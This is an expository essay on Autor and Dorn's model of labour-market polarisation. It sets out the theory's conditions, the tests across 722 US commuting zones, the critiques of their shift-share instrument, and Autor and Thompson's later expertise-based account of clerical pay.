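Low-skill workers keep moving into services as long as the manual wage rises faster than the pay for routine skill. Autor and Dorn worked out whether it does in the long run, when computers have become so cheap that they supply nearly all routine input.

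Suppose β = 0.8, μ = 0.2, and firms increase their use of computers by 10 log points. At this late stage, a fall of 2 log points in the price of computers is enough to cause that increase. Before anyone changes jobs, the effects are as follows.

- Goods output rises by 8 log points (10 × β). Abstract workers receive a fixed share of it, so their pay also rises by 8.
- Routine workers' share of goods output falls by 2 log points (10 × μ), because computers are doing more of the routine work. Their pay for a unit of skill therefore rises by 6.
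- The quantity of services has not changed, so consumers have 8 log points more goods for each unit of service. They will accept that mix only if services become dearer by 8/σ. A unit of service takes a unit of manual labour, so the manual wage rises by the same amount.

The table gives the results for four values of σ, in log points.

| σ | Manual wage | Pay for a unit of routine skill | Abstract wage | Where low-skill workers move |
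|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +16 | +6 | +8 | Services |
| 1 | +8 | +6 | +8 | Services |
| 1.25 | +6.4 | +6 | +8 | Services |
| 2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | Routine jobs |

In general, the manual wage rises in proportion to β/σ and routine pay in proportion to β − μ. Workers move into services if the first is larger. Dividing both by β gives Autor and Dorn's condition:

1/σ > (β − μ)/β

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.75. If σ is 1, the left-hand side is 1 and the condition holds. If σ is 2, the left-hand side is 0.5 and the condition fails. In the limit, all low-skill workers end up in services if the condition holds and in routine jobs if it fails. The second outcome would be the opposite of what happened in the United States, and it resembles the older two-group account, in which the lowest-paid work does worst.

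Autor and Dorn also describe the condition in words, saying that it must be easier to substitute computers for routine workers than goods for services. This description is exact only if β is 1. When β is smaller, the condition is easier to meet because more of the benefit from cheap computers goes to abstract workers and less to routine ones. If μ is larger than β, the condition holds for any value of σ.

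Routine pay rises in every row of the table, so routine workers need not become poorer in absolute terms for the theory to hold. They move because service work pays better relative to routine work than it did before. Routine pay can fall and later recover before the economy reaches the long run. Cheap computers replace routine workers, but they also make the few who remain more productive, since the two are not perfect substitutes.

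### When wages polarise as well

Autor and Dorn define wage polarisation strictly. The manual wage has to rise relative to routine pay and at least keep up with the abstract wage. In the long run, the abstract wage grows in proportion to β and the manual wage in proportion to β/σ, so the manual wage keeps up only if σ is no larger than 1. (One sentence in the December 2012 text has this backwards and asks for an elasticity "not less than unity". The equation it introduces requires σ to be 1 or less.)

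Any σ that meets this second condition also meets the first. If σ is no larger than 1, then 1/σ is at least 1, while (β − μ)/β, which equals 1 − μ/β, is below 1 because μ and β are positive. So in the long run wages can polarise only if employment does too, though employment can polarise alone, as in the row for σ = 1.25.

This result was important to Autor and Dorn because it showed that wage inequality need not grow for ever, even if technology always favours skilled workers and the number of skilled workers never increases. Computers keep raising how much a manager can produce, but if people want services along with the extra goods, the value of a cleaner's work rises too.

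American wages between 1980 and 2005 did not meet the strict definition of polarisation, since service workers' pay fell further behind that of managers and professionals. The model allows for this because its result describes only the limit as computer prices fall towards zero, and the gap between abstract and manual pay can widen before then.

When σ is 1, consumers spend a constant share of their money on services, so the total pay of service workers rises in step with the quantity of goods that consumers receive. At first consumers receive almost all the goods that firms make. As computers spread, the economy uses a growing share of its output, up to β, to make more computers. Abstract workers receive 1 − β of output throughout, so their pay grows faster than service workers' total pay, which is also divided among more and more people. The two wages grow at the same rate only once computers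 do nearly all the routine work.

It is therefore impossible to tell from 25 years of wage data whether σ is 1, in which case the gap between the top and the bottom eventually stops widening, or somewhat above 1, in which case it never does. Autor and Dorn did not estimate σ, β or μ. They inferred that the first condition held because workers had moved into services, which is what the model is meant to explain. Stronger evidence for the model had to come from its predictions about other outcomes.

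The limit is also too extreme to be a forecast. If σ is 1, abstract and manual workers eventually earn the same, and if σ is below 1, cleaners end up earning more than managers. A σ of 1 also means that consumers spend half their money on services from the start, while service occupations supplied about a tenth of all hours worked in 1980. Giving services a smaller weight in consumers' tastes, or changing the number of workers in each group, would make these levels more realistic without changing which wages grow faster.

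### From one economy to many local ones

Cleaners and hairdressers have to be near their customers, so if computers raise the demand for services, they should raise it most where they replace the most routine work. Autor and Dorn extended the model to many regions to predict how those regions should differ.

Computers cost the same everywhere, but regions differ in β because some make goods that need a lot of routine input and others make goods that depend more on abstract work. These differences, which Autor and Dorn took as given, can come from lasting advantages, such as a port or the climate, or from firms in the same trade clustering together. Goods can be shipped between regions at no cost, but services cannot be shipped. Only high-skill workers can move between regions, which simplifies the finding that college graduates move more readily. Autor and Dorn set σ at 1.

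When computers become cheaper, regions with a high β benefit most. Firms there buy more computers, output grows faster and abstract workers earn more. Those workers and their neighbours spend part of the extra income on local services, which become more expensive. High-skill workers from elsewhere move in until the higher cost of living and the extra competition for jobs cancel the advantage of moving. In the long run, if service prices rise by 10 log points more in one region than in another, the cost of living there rises by 5 log points more, so high-skill pay must also rise by 5 log points more to leave these workers equally well off in both places.

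Autor and Dorn drew four predictions from this. As computers get cheaper, places that start with more routine work should see:

1. faster adoption of computers, and more workers displaced from routine tasks;
2. more low-skill workers moving from routine jobs into service jobs;
3. larger pay rises for both abstract and manual work;
4. more high-skill workers arriving from elsewhere.

The third prediction is about pay in dollars. In the model, migration removes any lasting difference in what high-skill workers can buy with their pay, so a region with higher wages must have prices high enough to offset the difference. In practice, prices seem to offset only part of it. Autor and Dorn cited an estimate that higher prices may offset up to 40 per cent of the extra pay skilled workers receive in high-wage American cities.

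The fourth prediction is about where in the country high-skill jobs are located. Davis, Mengus and Michalski count the growing concentration of these jobs in certain places, the "great divergence", alongside polarisation as one of the most important features of advanced labour markets in the past quarter century. In Autor and Dorn's model, every high-skill worker eventually lives in the region with the highest β.

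These predictions are a stricter test of the model than the national trend. Rising incomes or changing tastes could expand service work nationwide, but they would not obviously expand it most in places that once had many clerks and machine operators. Autor and Dorn tested the predictions across 722 commuting zones, using each zone's routine employment share as a stand-in for β.

### The assumptions

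In the model, low-skill workers who leave routine jobs always move into service jobs. This follows from the assumptions that they cannot learn abstract work, become unemployed or stop working, and that they can all do service jobs equally well. Real clerks and machine operators could also retrain, retire early or fail to find work. The more of them did so, the less service employment would grow and the less competition from newcomers would hold down service pay. Finding out what happened to them requires data that follow individuals.

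Autor and Dorn also assume that computers replace the work of low-skill people who earn more than cleaners do. They do not derive this from any property of computers, and theorists only later tried to explain why automation began in the middle of the pay scale.

The model also keeps the number of workers of each type constant, although the share of hours worked by Americans with at least some college education rose from 42 per cent in 1980 to 62 per cent in 2005. In the model, more high-skill workers would produce more goods, which would raise demand for services, and high-skill pay would tend to fall relative to manual pay. Some of the pay growth in service jobs could therefore have come from the spread of education. Autor and Dorn left out rising education to show that inequality could stop rising even without it. They acknowledged that people respond to pay when they decide how long to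 study, and that this keeps wage gaps from growing or shrinking without limit.

In the regional version, the assumption that low-skill workers stay where they are affects the third prediction most. If they can move, some will take new service jobs in regions where service pay is rising, which will limit the rise. A region could then gain many service workers without their wages rising much and without its own former clerks becoming cleaners. Autor and Dorn expected the least educated workers to move towards these regions as well, and argued that this would not change the direction of the predictions. But if high-skill and low-skill workers can both move freely, everyone in the model may end up in a single region. Preventing that would require another assumption, such as that each region's goods become harder to sell as it makes more of them.

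## The test across 722 local labour markets: computers, routine jobs and service jobs

Autor and Dorn tested the model's predictions about places that differ in how much routine work they do. They used 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties with strong commuting ties within each group and weak ties between groups. The zones cover the whole US mainland, including rural areas, and their boundaries stay fixed over time. Autor and Dorn used census data on industries and occupations to follow the zones from 1950 to 2005.

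### Measuring routine work

Autor and Dorn started from the five job scores that Autor, Levy and Murnane had used in 2003, taken from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and reduced them to three. An occupation's routine score, R, is the average of its scores for finger dexterity and for working to set limits, tolerances or standards. Its abstract score, A, is the average for mathematics and for direction, control and planning. Its manual score, M, is for coordination of eye, hand and foot. All three run from 0 to 10. Routine task intensity (RTI) combines them:

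RTI = log(R) − log(M) − log(A)

A clerical job that scored 8 for routine work, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract would have an RTI of about 1.4. A cleaning job that scored 2, 4 and 1 would have an RTI of about −0.7.

Because the RTI formula uses logs, very low scores have a large effect on it. A manual score of 0.1 instead of 1 adds 2.3 to a job's RTI, more than the job would gain if its routine score rose from 1 to 9. Autor and Dorn limited this effect by raising the lowest 5 per cent of manual and abstract scores to the value at the 5th percentile. Even so, an occupation can rank as highly routine mainly because it involves little movement.

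Most of the occupations at the top of the ranking are ones the theory predicts, including secretaries, typists, file clerks, payroll clerks, bookkeepers, bank tellers and postal clerks. Those near the bottom include bus, taxi and lorry drivers, waiters, carpenters, electricians, cleaners and nursing aides, all of whom move around or deal with changing surroundings.

But butchers and pharmacists also rank near the top for routine work. Butchers score high because they make precise cuts by hand and do little mathematics or planning. Yet every carcass is different, and no computer of the 1980s could have cut one up. Pharmacists score high because they measure and count to exact limits and hardly need to coordinate hand and foot. Part of their work is easy to automate, but checking prescriptions and advising patients is not. The scores measure precision and dexterity, which are often, but not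 always, signs that a program could do the work.

Service jobs count as non-routine in Autor and Dorn's data largely because their index subtracts non-routine manual work. They had a good reason to include this term, since their theory separates cleaning from assembly work. Consoli, Marin and colleagues (2023), in *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, built an index without it. Their index treats manual dexterity and clerical accuracy as routine, and sets them against mathematics and language. On this index, service occupations averaged 0.35 in 1980, well above clerical occupations at 0.19.

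Another limitation is that the scores are fixed at their 1977 values, although Autor, Levy and Murnane had already found that tasks within occupations change. Consoli and colleagues matched the 1977 and 1991 scores to those in O*NET, the database that replaced the *Dictionary*, and followed 322 occupations from 1980 to 2010. Changes within occupations accounted for 37 per cent of the total fall in routine intensity, and for about two thirds of the fall in the 1990s. Consoli and colleagues advise caution, as the match between the two sources is imperfect, partly because analysts used the old scores as a reference when they wrote the first O*NET scores. Still, the results suggest that a measure based only on people changing occupations misses much of the decline in routine work.

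Among occupations that started out equally routine, those that lost the most routine work had faster growth in employment and wages. Some clerks therefore kept their jobs because the jobs changed, a possibility that Autor and Dorn's model leaves out.

### The routine employment share

Autor and Dorn called an occupation routine if it was in the third of 1980 employment with the highest RTI. A zone's routine employment share is the fraction of its workers in those occupations, so the national average in 1980 was 0.33 by construction. The cut-off is simple but discards information, because it treats an occupation just above it the same as a highly routine one such as typing, and an occupation just below it as not routine at all.

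The share of employment in routine jobs was 0.294 in the zone at the 20th percentile and 0.365 in the zone at the 80th. The difference is only 7.1 percentage points, and no large group of zones had very little routine work, so the test compares places with somewhat more of it to places with somewhat less.

A zone could have a high share of routine jobs because of its offices or its factories. An insurance centre with many clerks and a clothing town with many machine operators might have the same share, although later events could affect them very differently.

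### More computers and fewer routine jobs

The first prediction was that places with more routine work would adopt computers faster. Autor and Dorn measured adoption by the number of personal computers per employee, using data that the economists Mark Doms and Ethan Lewis had compiled from a private survey of businesses. The figures are adjusted for each workplace's industry and size, so a zone does not rank highly just because it has many banks. Autor and Dorn also compared zones within the same state. They assumed that workplaces had almost no personal computers in 1980, so they treated the 1990 level as growth over the decade.

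The coefficient on the routine employment share was 0.695 for the 1980s and 0.490 for the 1990s. These coefficients imply a difference between zones at the 20th and 80th percentiles of that share of about 5 computers per 100 employees in the 1980s and 3.5 in the 1990s.

These results fit the theory, but they cover only personal computers, which are mostly office tools. The data leave out the computer-controlled equipment that replaced machine operators. Places also adopted computers for reasons other than routine work. Beaudry, Doms and Lewis, whose 2010 study Autor and Dorn discuss, found that cities with a relatively large supply of skilled workers in 1980 adopted computers faster. If those cities also had many clerks, some of the effect attributed to routine work could be due to education.

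Zones with more routine work also lost more of it. For 1980 to 2005 the coefficient was −0.254 per decade, which means the share of workers in routine occupations fell by 1.8 percentage points more per decade in a zone at the 80th percentile of routine work than in a zone at the 20th.

This estimate is weak evidence about computers because it uses the routine share to predict its own later change. If a zone's factories had an unusually good year in 1980, its routine share would be temporarily high and would fall back afterwards whether or not anyone bought a computer. Zones may also have been growing more alike for older reasons, such as factories moving to cheaper places. At the estimated rate, a gap of 7.1 points between two zones shrinks to 5.3 in a decade, but the estimate doesn't show how much of this narrowing is due to computers. The prediction about service jobs is a better test because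 Autor and Dorn's definition of the routine share doesn't guarantee that it will hold.

### Growth in service jobs

Autor and Dorn compared each zone's routine share in 1980 with the change from 1980 to 2005 in the share of noncollege workers' hours spent in service occupations. The coefficient was 0.336, so where the routine share was 10 points higher, the noncollege service share rose by about 3.4 points more.

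The paper reports a difference of 3.2 percentage points between zones at the 80th and 20th percentiles. This does not match its other figures, because multiplying the coefficient of 0.336 by the gap of 7.1 points gives about 2.4. To reach 3.2, the coefficient would have to be about 0.45 or the gap about 9.5 points. Even 2.4 points is large compared with the 6.9-point rise in the national share over the same period.

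As with the national figures, this share can rise because the number of noncollege workers falls, even if a zone has no more cleaners and cooks than before. The faster growth could also come from people moving in. Autor and Dorn report that zones with more routine work attracted both workers with very high education and workers with very low education.

### What the timing implies

Autor and Dorn ran the same comparison for earlier and later periods. From 1950 to 1970 the coefficient was negative, meaning service jobs grew more slowly in places with more routine work. The coefficient was positive in the 1980s and 1990s and largest between 2000 and 2005.

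The change of sign is evidence against a long-running trend. If places with many clerks and machine operators had always been moving towards service work, for instance because they were large and rich, the coefficient should have been positive in the 1950s and 1960s too. The spread of computers is one possible reason for the later change.

But the early figures also show that service jobs were already growing more slowly in high-routine zones than in low-routine zones before computers arrived, which makes it harder to say what would have happened without them. The later estimates understate the effect of computers if that slower growth would have continued, but overstate it if high-routine zones had fallen behind and were due to catch up anyway.

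The peak after 2000 fits the theory less well. The link between routine work and computer adoption was weaker in the 1990s than in the 1980s. According to Consoli and colleagues, the routine intensity of American work also fell more than twice as fast in the 1990s as in the decade before or after. If computers moved workers directly from offices to restaurants, service jobs should have grown fastest around the same time. A delay is possible, because displaced workers may take years to change occupation and local spending may respond slowly. But import competition from China was also growing quickly after 2000, and it affected some of the same factory towns. Autor and Dorn also scaled the last period, which is only five years long, up to a ten-year rate, so the effect of a short-lived housing or spending boom would be doubled.

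### Controls for population and the minimum wage

Places differ in many ways that could affect demand for cooks and carers. Autor and Dorn measured several of these differences at the start of each period and included them in the comparison.

Some measures describe who lives in a zone. Older people need more home care, and households where women have jobs may buy more meals and childcare. College graduates have more money to spend on services, while immigrants without a college education may be willing to provide these services for less. Other measures, such as unemployment and the share of jobs in manufacturing, describe the local economy.

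The real value of the minimum wage fell in the 1980s, which mattered most in places where many people earned close to it. Autor and Dorn therefore also controlled for the share of workers whose pay was low enough for the minimum wage to affect them.

The relationship between routine work and service jobs remained after Autor and Dorn added all these controls, but the controls cannot rule out every other cause. For example, a zone's starting level of education does not show how quickly education rose there afterwards. The controls also do not solve the problem of temporary conditions in 1980, for which Autor and Dorn needed a different method.

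### The instrument from 1950

An instrument is a variable used to isolate the part of a cause that is unrelated to other influences on the outcome. Autor and Dorn wanted to isolate the long-standing part of each zone's routine share, so they predicted it from the industries the zone had in 1950, three decades before service jobs began to grow:

predicted share = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment in 1950 × routine share of that industry's workers in 1950)

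The second term comes from workers in all other states, so local conditions do not affect it. Suppose the only industries are insurance, where 60 per cent of workers elsewhere have routine jobs, and farming, where 20 per cent do. A zone with 30 per cent of its workers in insurance and the rest in farming has a predicted routine share of 0.32. If insurance employs 40 per cent, the predicted share is 0.36.

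The first stage of the calculation measures how closely a zone's actual routine share follows its predicted share, and the second uses only the predicted differences to explain the growth in service jobs. The first-stage coefficient was 1.06 in 1950, so a zone whose predicted share was 10 points higher had an actual share about 10.6 points higher. By 2000 the coefficient was 0.27, so a 10-point difference in the share predicted from 1950 industries went with a difference of only 2.7 points in the actual share.

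Autor and Dorn describe routine specialisation from the 1980s onwards as "largely pre-determined by industry structure in 1950". The figure for 2000 shows how much of that pattern had faded. A small first-stage coefficient is usable if it is estimated precisely, but it magnifies errors. The second-stage estimate is in effect the link between 1950 industries and later service growth, divided by the first-stage coefficient. If 1950 industries affect service jobs through some other route, dividing by 0.27 makes the error almost four times as large as dividing by 1.06. The instrument is therefore most vulnerable to this error in the period when the relationship between routine work and service jobs was strongest.

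The coefficient for service jobs was 0.192 per decade with the instrument, or 0.149 when all the controls were added. These figures imply a difference of about 1.4 or 1.1 percentage points a decade between zones at the 20th and 80th percentiles in 1980. The simple comparison over 25 years gives roughly 0.13 a decade, so the instrument does not reduce the estimate.

The estimate rose when Autor and Dorn used only differences between zones that went back to 1950, so temporary conditions are unlikely to explain the result. If a factory boom in 1980 had produced it, the estimate should have shrunk. It might have risen because the actual routine share is a noisy measure of a zone's lasting specialisation, and noise pulls a simple estimate towards zero. It might also have risen because 1950 industries influenced service jobs in ways unrelated to computers.

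### What must be true for the instrument to be valid

The instrument shows a causal effect only if, after controls, a zone's industries in 1950 are related to its later growth in service jobs through routine work alone. The 1950 pattern is too early for computers to have caused it, but something else could still have affected the same industries after 1980.

This kind of instrument is called a shift-share instrument. It multiplies local shares, usually of industries, by a national figure for each industry. The best-known version, the Bartik instrument, uses national industry growth rates. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments*, showed that its usual use depends on the local shares being exogenous, meaning unrelated to other causes of the change under study. In effect, the method combines a separate comparison for each industry and weights some more heavily than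 others.

For Autor and Dorn, one such comparison would be between zones with many clothing workers in 1950 and zones with few. It is valid only if service jobs would have grown at the same rate in both without cheap computers. The same condition must hold for insurance, steel and every other industry that carries much weight. The clothing comparison looks doubtful, because foreign competition closed many clothing factories, and their former workers might have taken service jobs even without personal computers.

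In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) describe another way to justify these instruments. The local shares need not be exogenous if the national figures are exogenous and there are many of them. Suppose a government gave subsidies to industries by lottery. Places with different industries would receive different amounts of support, but only by chance, so an economist could safely use those differences.

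That argument does not suit Autor and Dorn's instrument, because the national figure, the routine share of an industry's workers, is far from random. Industries with many machine operators differ from others in their pay, unions and exposure to foreign trade. The instrument therefore has to rely on the local shares.

Borusyak and colleagues are sceptical of that approach when the shares are "generic", meaning they measure a place's exposure to many different shocks. Their examples of shares suited to a particular question come from immigration research, which uses the number of earlier migrants from each country. Industry shares are generic because any event that affects an industry affects the places that specialise in it. By this standard, the 1950 industry mix is a weak basis for a claim about computers alone.

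Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, make the related point that the initial industry shares are an outcome of the local economy, since firms and workers chose where to go. But they accept that the best approach depends on the application, and that relying on the shares may be suitable where the economic model takes them as given. Autor and Dorn's model takes regional specialisation as given, so the method is consistent with the model, but this does not show that the places were otherwise alike.

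Autor and Dorn's estimates may also be less precise than they appear. They allowed for unobserved shocks shared by zones in the same state, but two clothing towns in different states can share shocks too. Adão and colleagues found in simulations that ignoring this can make estimates from shift-share designs look much more certain than they are. The correction developed for this problem assumes that the national figures are as good as random, so it does not directly apply to an instrument that relies on the shares.

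The instrument rules out explanations based on short-lived local conditions and on changes in industry that came after computers. It does little to separate computers from other lasting changes that affected the same industries, so Autor and Dorn had to examine those changes, including offshoring, one by one.

### From differences between zones to the national effect

The comparison between zones measures how much more service work grew in some zones than in others. Even a perfect comparison would not show how many service jobs computers created nationwide, because the price of computers fell everywhere at once and no zone shows what would have happened without the fall.

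Suppose the country consisted of two zones of equal size, and cheap computers raised the share of noncollege workers in service jobs by 3 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second. The difference between the zones would be 2 points, and the national effect would be 4. If computers had instead lowered the share by 1 point in the first zone and raised it by 1 in the second, the difference would still be 2 points, but the national effect would be zero.

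Multiplying the coefficient by the average routine share does not solve the problem. It gives about 11 percentage points (0.336 × 0.33), more than the entire national rise of 6.9. The calculation assumes that computers would have had no effect in a place without routine jobs, and it implies that the noncollege service share there would have fallen by about 4 points. No zone had a routine share near zero, so the data cannot test either claim.

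Trade and migration also connect the zones. When computers make goods cheaper to produce in one region, people elsewhere can buy those goods too and may then spend more on local services. This raises service work everywhere, which comparing zones doesn't capture. Migration can instead make the comparison overstate the growth in service work. If cooks move from a low-routine zone to a high-routine one, the gap in service employment widens even though the number of cooks in the country hasn't changed.

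The national effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the local differences suggest. Calculating it would require a full model of how people and goods move between regions. It would also require estimates of how readily consumers switch between goods and services and how readily firms replace workers with computers, and Autor and Dorn estimated neither.

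## The test on wages, and the rival explanations Autor and Dorn examined

The growth in service jobs could have come from rising demand for services, or from clerks and machine operators who lost their jobs and could find work only in fields such as cleaning and food service. In the second case, service pay would have fallen. Autor and Dorn's model implies that it should instead have risen most in the places with the most routine work. They tested this on the wages of 5.4 million noncollege workers in 1980 and 2005.

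### How the wage test works

Autor and Dorn took each occupation group separately and fitted an equation of this form:

log hourly wage = zone effect + year effect + λ × (zone's routine share in 1980, counted only in 2005) + effects of the worker's own characteristics

The zone effect removes lasting differences in pay between zones, such as high wages in New York. The year effect removes pay growth common to all zones. λ then measures how much faster a group's pay grew where the routine share had been higher. If λ is 0.4, the group's pay grew 4 log points more over the 25 years in a zone with a routine share 10 percentage points higher.

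Autor and Dorn control for workers' characteristics so that a zone's service pay does not appear to rise merely because its cleaners became older or better schooled. They also leave out people with any college education, because their arrival in service jobs had raised average service pay nationally.

Service wages rose by about 3 log points more in a zone whose routine share was 7 points higher, roughly the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles. Machine operators' wages fell by a similar amount. Service workers therefore gained about 6 log points more on machine operators in the more routine zone than in the less routine one. The model predicts such a gain because computers lower the pay for routine skill relative to the pay for manual work.

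The effect is modest but not trivial, given that the pay of noncollege service workers rose by only 11 log points nationally. The sample has millions of observations, but everyone in a zone has the same routine share, so the comparison rests on 722 zones. The wage test also uses data from only two years, so it cannot show whether wages in these places were already moving apart before 1980, whereas Autor and Dorn traced service employment back to 1950.

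### Why the wages are nominal

These wages are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for local prices. Dividing by the national price index would take the same amount off pay growth in every zone, so it would not affect comparisons between zones. Adjusting for local prices would need a separate price index for each commuting zone, and no official one exists.

Nominal pay is the right measure for testing the model's prediction about demand. Goods cost the same everywhere in the model, so a restaurant that pays its cooks more than restaurants elsewhere must be able to charge more for its meals. But nominal pay doesn't show how well the cooks live, because it ignores local prices. If higher prices for housing and services offset 40 per cent of the gain, the upper figure Autor and Dorn cited for skilled workers, a service worker would keep less than 2 of the extra 3 log points. Low-paid workers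 may keep even less, because rent takes more of their income.

Rising local prices could also produce the result without any rise in demand for services. In a city where rents are climbing, employers may have to pay cleaners more to keep them. But rising rents should also push up machine operators' pay, which fell, so living costs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Clerical workers: fewer jobs, higher pay

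The results for clerical and retail sales workers do not fit, because their employment fell in zones with more routine work (a coefficient of −0.277) while their wages rose (0.337). For two zones whose routine shares differed by 7 points, these coefficients imply that the group's share of employment fell by about 2 percentage points more in the more routine zone, and that its pay rose by over 2 log points more.

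The model implies that pay for routine work, including clerical work, should have fallen relative to other pay, yet clerical pay in these zones rose nearly as much as service pay. This makes the service result harder to interpret. Autor and Dorn inferred that demand for services was rising because service pay and employment rose together. But if clerical pay could rise while clerical jobs disappeared, something other than demand for a particular occupation may have been raising pay in these zones.

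Pay rose in offices, shops and restaurants but fell in factories, so the wage results fit a divide between factory work and other work at least as well as one between routine and manual work. Anything else that hurt manufacturing in these places could have contributed to this pattern. Autor and Dorn acknowledged that the clerical figures weaken their wage results.

Their explanation was that the least skilled clerical work disappeared first. If a firm replaces its typists and filing clerks with computers and keeps the secretaries who organise the office, average clerical pay rises even though nobody got a raise. This resembles the selection effect in their model.

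Autor and Dorn had little evidence for this. Their task scores were fixed at 1977 values, so they could not show that the remaining clerical work had become more demanding, let alone that it had done so most in the routine-intensive zones. The census does not follow individuals over time, so they could not tell whether the clerks who left had earned less than those who stayed. Grouping clerks with shop assistants also made this harder to test. Shop assistants, like waiters, have to be near their customers, so stronger local spending could have raised their pay whatever happened in offices.

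### Autor and Thompson's explanation

In *Expertise*, Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) listed the 2013 results among the evidence for a longstanding puzzle about why wages in routine occupations had not consistently fallen even though employment in them had shrunk. They argued that automation's effect on pay depends on whether it removes the easier or the harder parts of a job.

They start from two occupations that both did a great deal of routine work in 1980.

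| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly wage, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly wage, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that need training and judgement. They also took over the more skilled work of inventory clerks, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, and left them with counting, weighing and stocking. Accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

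The model behind this ranks workers and tasks on a single scale of expertise. A worker can do every task at or below their own level and none above it. Each job bundles several tasks, and the worker must do all those that machines cannot. Every job also includes some generic tasks that anyone can do.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, with workers spread evenly along it. Bookkeeping consists of posting entries (level 20) and tracing errors (level 60). Stockroom work consists of pricing goods (also level 20) and carrying boxes, which anyone can do. At first, 40 per cent of workers can do bookkeeping and 80 per cent can do stockroom work. Then computers take over every task up to level 30. Now anyone can work in the stockroom, so more people enter and pay falls. Bookkeeping still requires someone at level 60, but each bookkeeper handles more accounts, and pay rises.

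The example also exposes a gap in the argument. Losing the easy task has not made bookkeeping harder to enter, since 40 per cent of workers could do it before and 40 per cent can do it now. In the formal model, the number of workers in such a job stays constant and falls only relative to jobs that have just opened up to everyone. But the number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third. Autor and Thompson allow that the reason may be simpler, that firms need only so much bookkeeping and fewer clerks can now supply it. Their model rules this out by assuming that buyers spend more in total on an occupation's output when it gets cheaper.

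### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson used the wording of official job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. Specialists use words that are rare in ordinary English and appear mainly in one field, as "elasticity" does in economics. A standard guide to word frequency, drawn from school and college reading, gives each word a score that combines both properties. On its scale, "luminance" is almost a thousand times less common than "color". A task's expertise score is the average score of its words, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

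The method oddly counts "mop" as a rare word, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores with a list of words that ten-year-olds know. It also tends to give better-paid managerial occupations lower scores, because the descriptions of executive jobs use vague, everyday phrases such as "improve efficiency". Even so, the measure correlates well with pay. An occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 more in 2018.

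Autor and Thompson then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in the 2018 edition of O*NET. They used a language model to convert each task into coordinates that represent its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close neighbour in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had none in 1977. For file clerks, this method counts punching data onto cards as a removed task and typing data into a computer as an added one, although a reader might call them the same task done on different equipment.

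The table shows how changes in an occupation's tasks were related to its pay and employment between 1980 and 2018, in log points per decade. Each estimate holds the other kind of change constant and compares occupations within the same broad group.

| Change in the occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8 | −5.1 |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 per cent | +3.3 | +14.3 |

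More tasks went with higher pay and more jobs, as one would expect if employers wanted more of that kind of work. Greater expertise went with higher pay but fewer jobs, the pattern seen in clerical work.

These are correlations, and many things change an occupation over four decades. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson had a language model sort the tasks into routine, abstract and manual, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they checked. Routine tasks fell from half of all listed tasks in 1977 to under a third in 2018, though the fall was much smaller when weighted by employment, from 42 to 36 per cent. They then calculated how much each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks and nothing else. Pay rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell, relative to other occupations, in those with a predicted loss.

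### Does it solve the clerical puzzle?

Expertise changed in the right direction for office work, rising more in clerical and administrative jobs than in any of the other 11 broad groups, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade. Going by the estimates in the table, that would have raised clerical pay by about half a log point a decade, whereas pay actually rose by about 4. The same rise in expertise would account for roughly a quarter of the group's fall in employment share. Its real contribution could be larger, because rare words are a noisy measure of expertise and noise tends to make an estimated effect too small.

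The test using routine tasks has a related problem. A predicted gain of one standard deviation in expertise was associated with about 5 log points of extra pay growth per decade, but with a measured gain in expertise of only 0.04 standard deviations. A gain that small should raise pay by less than 1 log point. Either the measure misses most of the change in these jobs, or their pay was growing for other reasons. One possible reason is the pay premium for expertise, which nearly doubled between 1980 and 2018.

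The employment evidence is thinnest for the clerical jobs that declined most. Autor and Thompson had to leave typists and bank tellers out of the routine-task test because all their tasks counted as routine, and removing those tasks would leave no job to measure. Among the 300 remaining occupations, a predicted gain in expertise had no significant relationship with employment. A clear negative relationship appeared only after they dropped four more occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and office machine operators. Autor and Thompson say these cases conflict with their model, which assumes that every job contains something machines cannot do.

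The explanations also differ on who gained. Autor and Dorn argue that average clerical pay rose because the lowest-paid clerks left, while Autor and Thompson argue that clerks who stayed could earn more because the remaining jobs were harder to fill. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who held a job from changes in what it paid a given worker. They found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell the two apart.

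Finally, they compare occupations across the whole country, using one national description for each, whereas the 2013 puzzle is that clerical pay rose more in places that had more routine work to begin with. *Expertise* could explain this if offices in those places automated more of their simple tasks. That is plausible, since they adopted personal computers faster, but showing it would require job descriptions from individual zones. The theory also does not explain why machine operators did badly in both pay and employment. Their case fits the older account, in which machines reduce the amount of work an occupation has to do. The expertise argument gives a credible reason why pay can rise in a shrinking office occupation, but it does not resolve the problems with the 2013 wage results.

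### Offshoring

Autor and Dorn also considered other reasons why service jobs might have grown fastest in routine-intensive zones. When they added a measure of each rival explanation to the comparison, the routine share still predicted the growth of service jobs each time.

Offshoring was the most serious rival explanation. Work that follows set procedures is easy to program, but it is also easy to describe to a contractor in another country. A clerk whose job moves abroad needs a new one, as does a clerk replaced by software. Autor and Dorn scored occupations by whether they require face-to-face contact or presence at a particular place, and averaged the scores in each zone. The correlation between this measure and the routine share was 0.66. When they included both measures, offshorability had no additional explanatory power.

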